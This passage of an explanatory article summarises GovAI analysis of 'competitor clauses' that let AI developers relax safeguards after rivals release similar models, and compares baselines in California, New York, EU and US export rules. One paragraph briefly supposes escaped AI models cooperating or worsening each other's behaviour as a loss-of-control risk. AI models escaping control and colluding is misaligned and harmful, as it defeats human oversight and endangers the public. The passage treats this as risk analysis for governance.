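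For accidents, the number of users matters more than the number of attackers. The GovAI researchers give the examples of bad health advice and of chatbots that worsen a user's mental illness. People harmed this way were not looking for a dangerous model, so the existence of a worse one elsewhere does not protect them. Suppose a rival has 10 million users and seriously harms 10 in every million each year, while a larger company has 100 million users and harms 2 in every million. Together they harm 300 people a year. If the larger company relaxes its safeguards until it harms 9 in every million, it is still safer per user than its rival, but the total rises to 1,000 people a year.

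The argument is weaker still for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model itself. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, adding a second, independent model with the same chance nearly doubles the risk. Several escaped models might also cooperate, or make each other's behaviour worse. A rival's poor safeguards are therefore no reason for a developer to relax its own against this danger.

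### How one release can lower standards everywhere

The GovAI researchers argue that the clauses could erode standards even if every company judged these questions correctly, because the least responsible developer would set the baseline for everyone. One release could lead several companies to lower their safeguards at once. Alternatively, each company could make a small reduction that seems justified by itself, and the reductions would add up like the 2-point releases in the previous section.

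A fall in safeguards may also be hard to reverse. Suppose five companies have strong safeguards and a sixth releases an equally capable model with weak ones. The five lower theirs to just above the sixth's. If the sixth then improves, each of the five can still cite the other four as rivals without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's clause would prevent them from going below the sixth company's original level, but would not require them to restore the safeguards they had before.

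Meta's February 2025 framework has a more extreme version of the problem. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies publish equally dangerous models, neither is critical under a literal reading, because the scenario could still occur with only one of them. The GovAI researchers say it is unclear how Meta applies this definition.

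They compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who breathes in asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold them all liable. An AI company that recognised a danger, introduced safeguards and later removed them because a competitor had none could face a similar claim. Its lawyers might therefore advise against using a clause that its safety policy permits.

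The companies have a serious reason for wanting the clauses, though. Strict safeguards cost money even when a rival's release means they prevent little harm. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. A rival without such monitoring can spend that computing on better models. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI called in late November 2026 for leading developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, partly so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage.

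OpenAI also said that it had paused the training and testing of its most powerful models in September, even though this hurt its competitive position. So a company can sometimes act alone, but one pause does not show that it could do so for years. The GovAI researchers note that strong safety can also benefit a company by attracting customers and staff and preparing it for future laws.

The case for relaxing a safeguard is therefore strong only when the threat is deliberate misuse, the rival's model has open weights and is at least as capable at the dangerous task, and the people most likely to cause harm can easily use that model. OpenAI's clause doesn't explicitly require any of this, but the condition that total risk must not meaningfully increase should rule out most of the bad cases, if OpenAI assesses it honestly and has the information to do so.

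### What the laws count as already available

Lawmakers have used the same idea for different purposes, and with very different lists.

| Rule | What counts as already available | Does it move? | Who has to show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public information from any source except a foundation model | Yes, as people publish more | The Act does not say; the developer judges first |
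| New York, RAISE Act | Apparently the same as in California | Yes | As in California |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | The most advanced general-purpose models, open or closed | Yes, with the frontier | The developer, if its model exceeds 10^25 operations |
| EU Code of Practice, security | Any superior model with downloadable weights | Yes, with open releases | The developer that claims the exemption |
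| US export rule of January 2025 | The most powerful open-weight model | Yes, until the rule's withdrawal | The exporter |

### California and New York

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes risks from information a model outputs if substantially similar information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. Foundation models are general-purpose AI models trained on broad data, whether open-weight or closed.

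The exclusion therefore resembles the *No AI* rule from the Welsh example. The risk from a model's explanation of a dangerous step does not count if a library book explains the step in much the same way, but it still counts if the only other source is a rival's open-weight chatbot. A developer in California cannot use a competitor's release to reduce the risks it has to report, although the company clauses allow this.

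The vetoed bill, SB 1047, had a looser exclusion. It applied to harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a "covered model", meaning one above the bill's computing and cost thresholds. A smaller open-weight model was not covered, so its answers could have counted as an existing public source. SB 53 changed "covered model" to "foundation model", which excludes all foundation models from the baseline.

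The exclusion in SB 53 has no fixed date, so the baseline grows as people publish more. The Act does not settle whether a chatbot's answer to a dangerous question counts as public once somebody posts it on a website. A developer could claim that it does, because the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model.

Two features limit how much a developer can exclude. First, the exclusion covers only information. A model that corrects a user's mistakes as they happen gives help that no book can, and one that carries out a cyberattack by itself does more than provide information. Second, the public version must be in substantially similar form. A developer would struggle to argue that facts scattered over 40 technical papers are substantially similar to a single clear plan that combines them.

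SB 53 does not specify who must prove that information is public. In practice, the developer decides first, when it assesses its model, and the state's attorney general would have to challenge that decision in court. An outsider may find it hard to get the attorney general to act, because a developer need not publish the dangerous answers it compared with public sources.

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 without such an exclusion. The tests in that version were whether a developer's model had caused or materially enabled a critical harm and, if another person had inflicted the harm, whether the developer's activities were a substantial factor and whether the developer could reasonably have prevented it. A court could have considered public information under those tests, but the bill did not automatically exclude it. The final version,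 which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely and appears to contain the same exclusion.

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a new general-purpose model needs extra regulation depends on how it compares with existing ones. A model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The comparison includes closed models, so a powerful system raises the threshold even if only its developer's customers can use it.

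A model can thus fall below the standard without changing, because others have improved. That makes sense if the aim is to focus regulators on the frontier, where the risks are least familiar, but less so as a measure of danger, since a model does not become safer when others overtake it.

The presumption at 10^25 operations keeps the standard from moving freely. To escape it, a developer must give substantiated arguments that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can reject them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as technology develops. A developer therefore cannot escape these duties just by announcing that a competitor has overtaken it.

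The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has a rule more like Google DeepMind's. Its sixth commitment requires signatories to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. A model is exempt if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download.

This rule improves on Google DeepMind's clause in two ways. It counts only downloadable models, so a poorly guarded closed model does not qualify. It also requires the company's model to be inferior, whereas Google DeepMind's clause requires only that it not be meaningfully different. But the Code does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. A model could be worse than an open rival on most tests but better at biology, which would give someone who wanted that capability good reason to steal it.

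The exemption could also take effect quickly. If open models stay six months behind the frontier, as on Epoch AI's stricter measure, a company might have to guard a new frontier model under this commitment for only half a year. That is acceptable if the open model is better at every dangerous task. If it is better only on average, the company would be relaxing security on a model that may still be more capable at some of those tasks.

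The GovAI researchers conclude that the Code seems to let a company compare its model with open models when deciding on security, but leaves it unclear whether the company may weaken its other safeguards for the same reason. The Code allows some comparisons elsewhere. For example, OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it need not update its report on a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the Code.

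### The withdrawn American export rule

In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. As with other American export controls, exporters would have had to classify their own models and would have been liable for any mistakes.

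The comparison with open models made no difference at first. The largest well-known open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so closed models of similar power were already below the main threshold of 10^26. The comparison would have started to matter once somebody published a model trained above that threshold. After that, each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models from control, and the government could not have reversed this without changing the rule.

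The rule followed the same reasoning as the EU's Code, that controlling a closed model achieves little if a foreign buyer can download a better one. But the rule also gave outsiders influence over American policy, because a Chinese company could have removed the controls on some American models by publishing a stronger open model. An American company could have done the same to a competitor's models. The Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, so nobody found out how exporters would have proved that an open model was more powerful than theirs.
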